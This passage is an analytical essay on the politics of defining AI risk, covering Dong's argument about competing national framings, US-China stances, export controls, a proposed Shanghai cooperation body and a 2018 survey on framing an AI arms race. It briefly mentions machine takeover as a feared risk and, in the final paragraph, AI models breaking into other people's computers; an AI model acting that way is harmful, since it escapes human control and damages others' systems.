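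Dong (2025), in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, doubts that AI's greatest risk can be described neutrally. The dangers of nuclear weapons, such as blast and radiation, could be measured, but nobody can prove to everyone whether the worst risk from AI is mass unemployment, discrimination or a machine takeover. Dong argues that each player therefore promotes the definition that favours it. American talk of existential risk from frontier models gives Silicon Valley the central role, as both the source of the danger and the solution to it. Europe's talk of ethics builds on its strength in regulation, and China's claim that AI safety is a "global public good" challenges Western control of the subject. Companies likewise choose safety tests that suit their own methods.

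Much of this is true, and the quarrel over "SI" and "AI" is a small example. But the match between countries and definitions has not lasted. A year after Dong's article, Xi talked about keeping AI under human control while Trump resisted guardrails. If the fear of losing control mainly served American interests, Trump would have had little reason to drop it.

Nuclear and environmental dangers were also less objective at the time than Dong suggests. Officials disputed both the harm from fallout and the spread of acid rain, and they disagreed less once scientists on both sides began to share measurements. There is little such sharing on AI so far, though public reports of accidents such as the one at Hugging Face are a start. Dong still sees room for cooperation, and argues for practical safeguards and for several systems of governance that learn from each other instead of one global agreement.

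Countries outside the contest worry that safety may become a pretext for denying them technology, as Pakistan has warned. The 1963 test ban is a precedent, because it did little to constrain the superpowers but held back newcomers. One test of good faith is whether a control would lapse once the buyer adopted proper safeguards. Bessent's defence of the American lead doesn't suggest that the chip limits would lapse in that case.

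China has tried to turn this resentment to its advantage. At the Shanghai conference in July 2025 where Hinton spoke, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China offered to host in Shanghai. He presented it partly as a way to keep AI from being limited to a few countries and companies. Such a body could spread safety standards to countries outside the bilateral talks. It would also give Beijing influence over what counts as safe, so an American government that opposes global rules is unlikely to support the organization.

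*Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, reports a survey experiment that offers some evidence on whether the description changes people's opinions. In 2018 they surveyed 2,000 American adults, all of whom read a short account of an AI arms race with China. Some then read an argument that the United States should stay ahead, others that the race was dangerous, and others that the two peoples shared a common humanity. All then rated two policies: investing more in military AI, and working hard to cooperate with China even if that meant giving up some American advantages.

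On the whole, people mildly favoured both cooperating and investing, as if they saw no conflict between them. Only the group that had read about the dangers of the race agreed clearly more with cooperating than with investing. The appeal to common humanity had no such effect. This is weak evidence about governments, since the respondents were members of the public who read a paragraph years before AI models began breaking into other people's computers. Still, it suggests that explaining what the race itself could cause may persuade more people than calling AI a common enemy.
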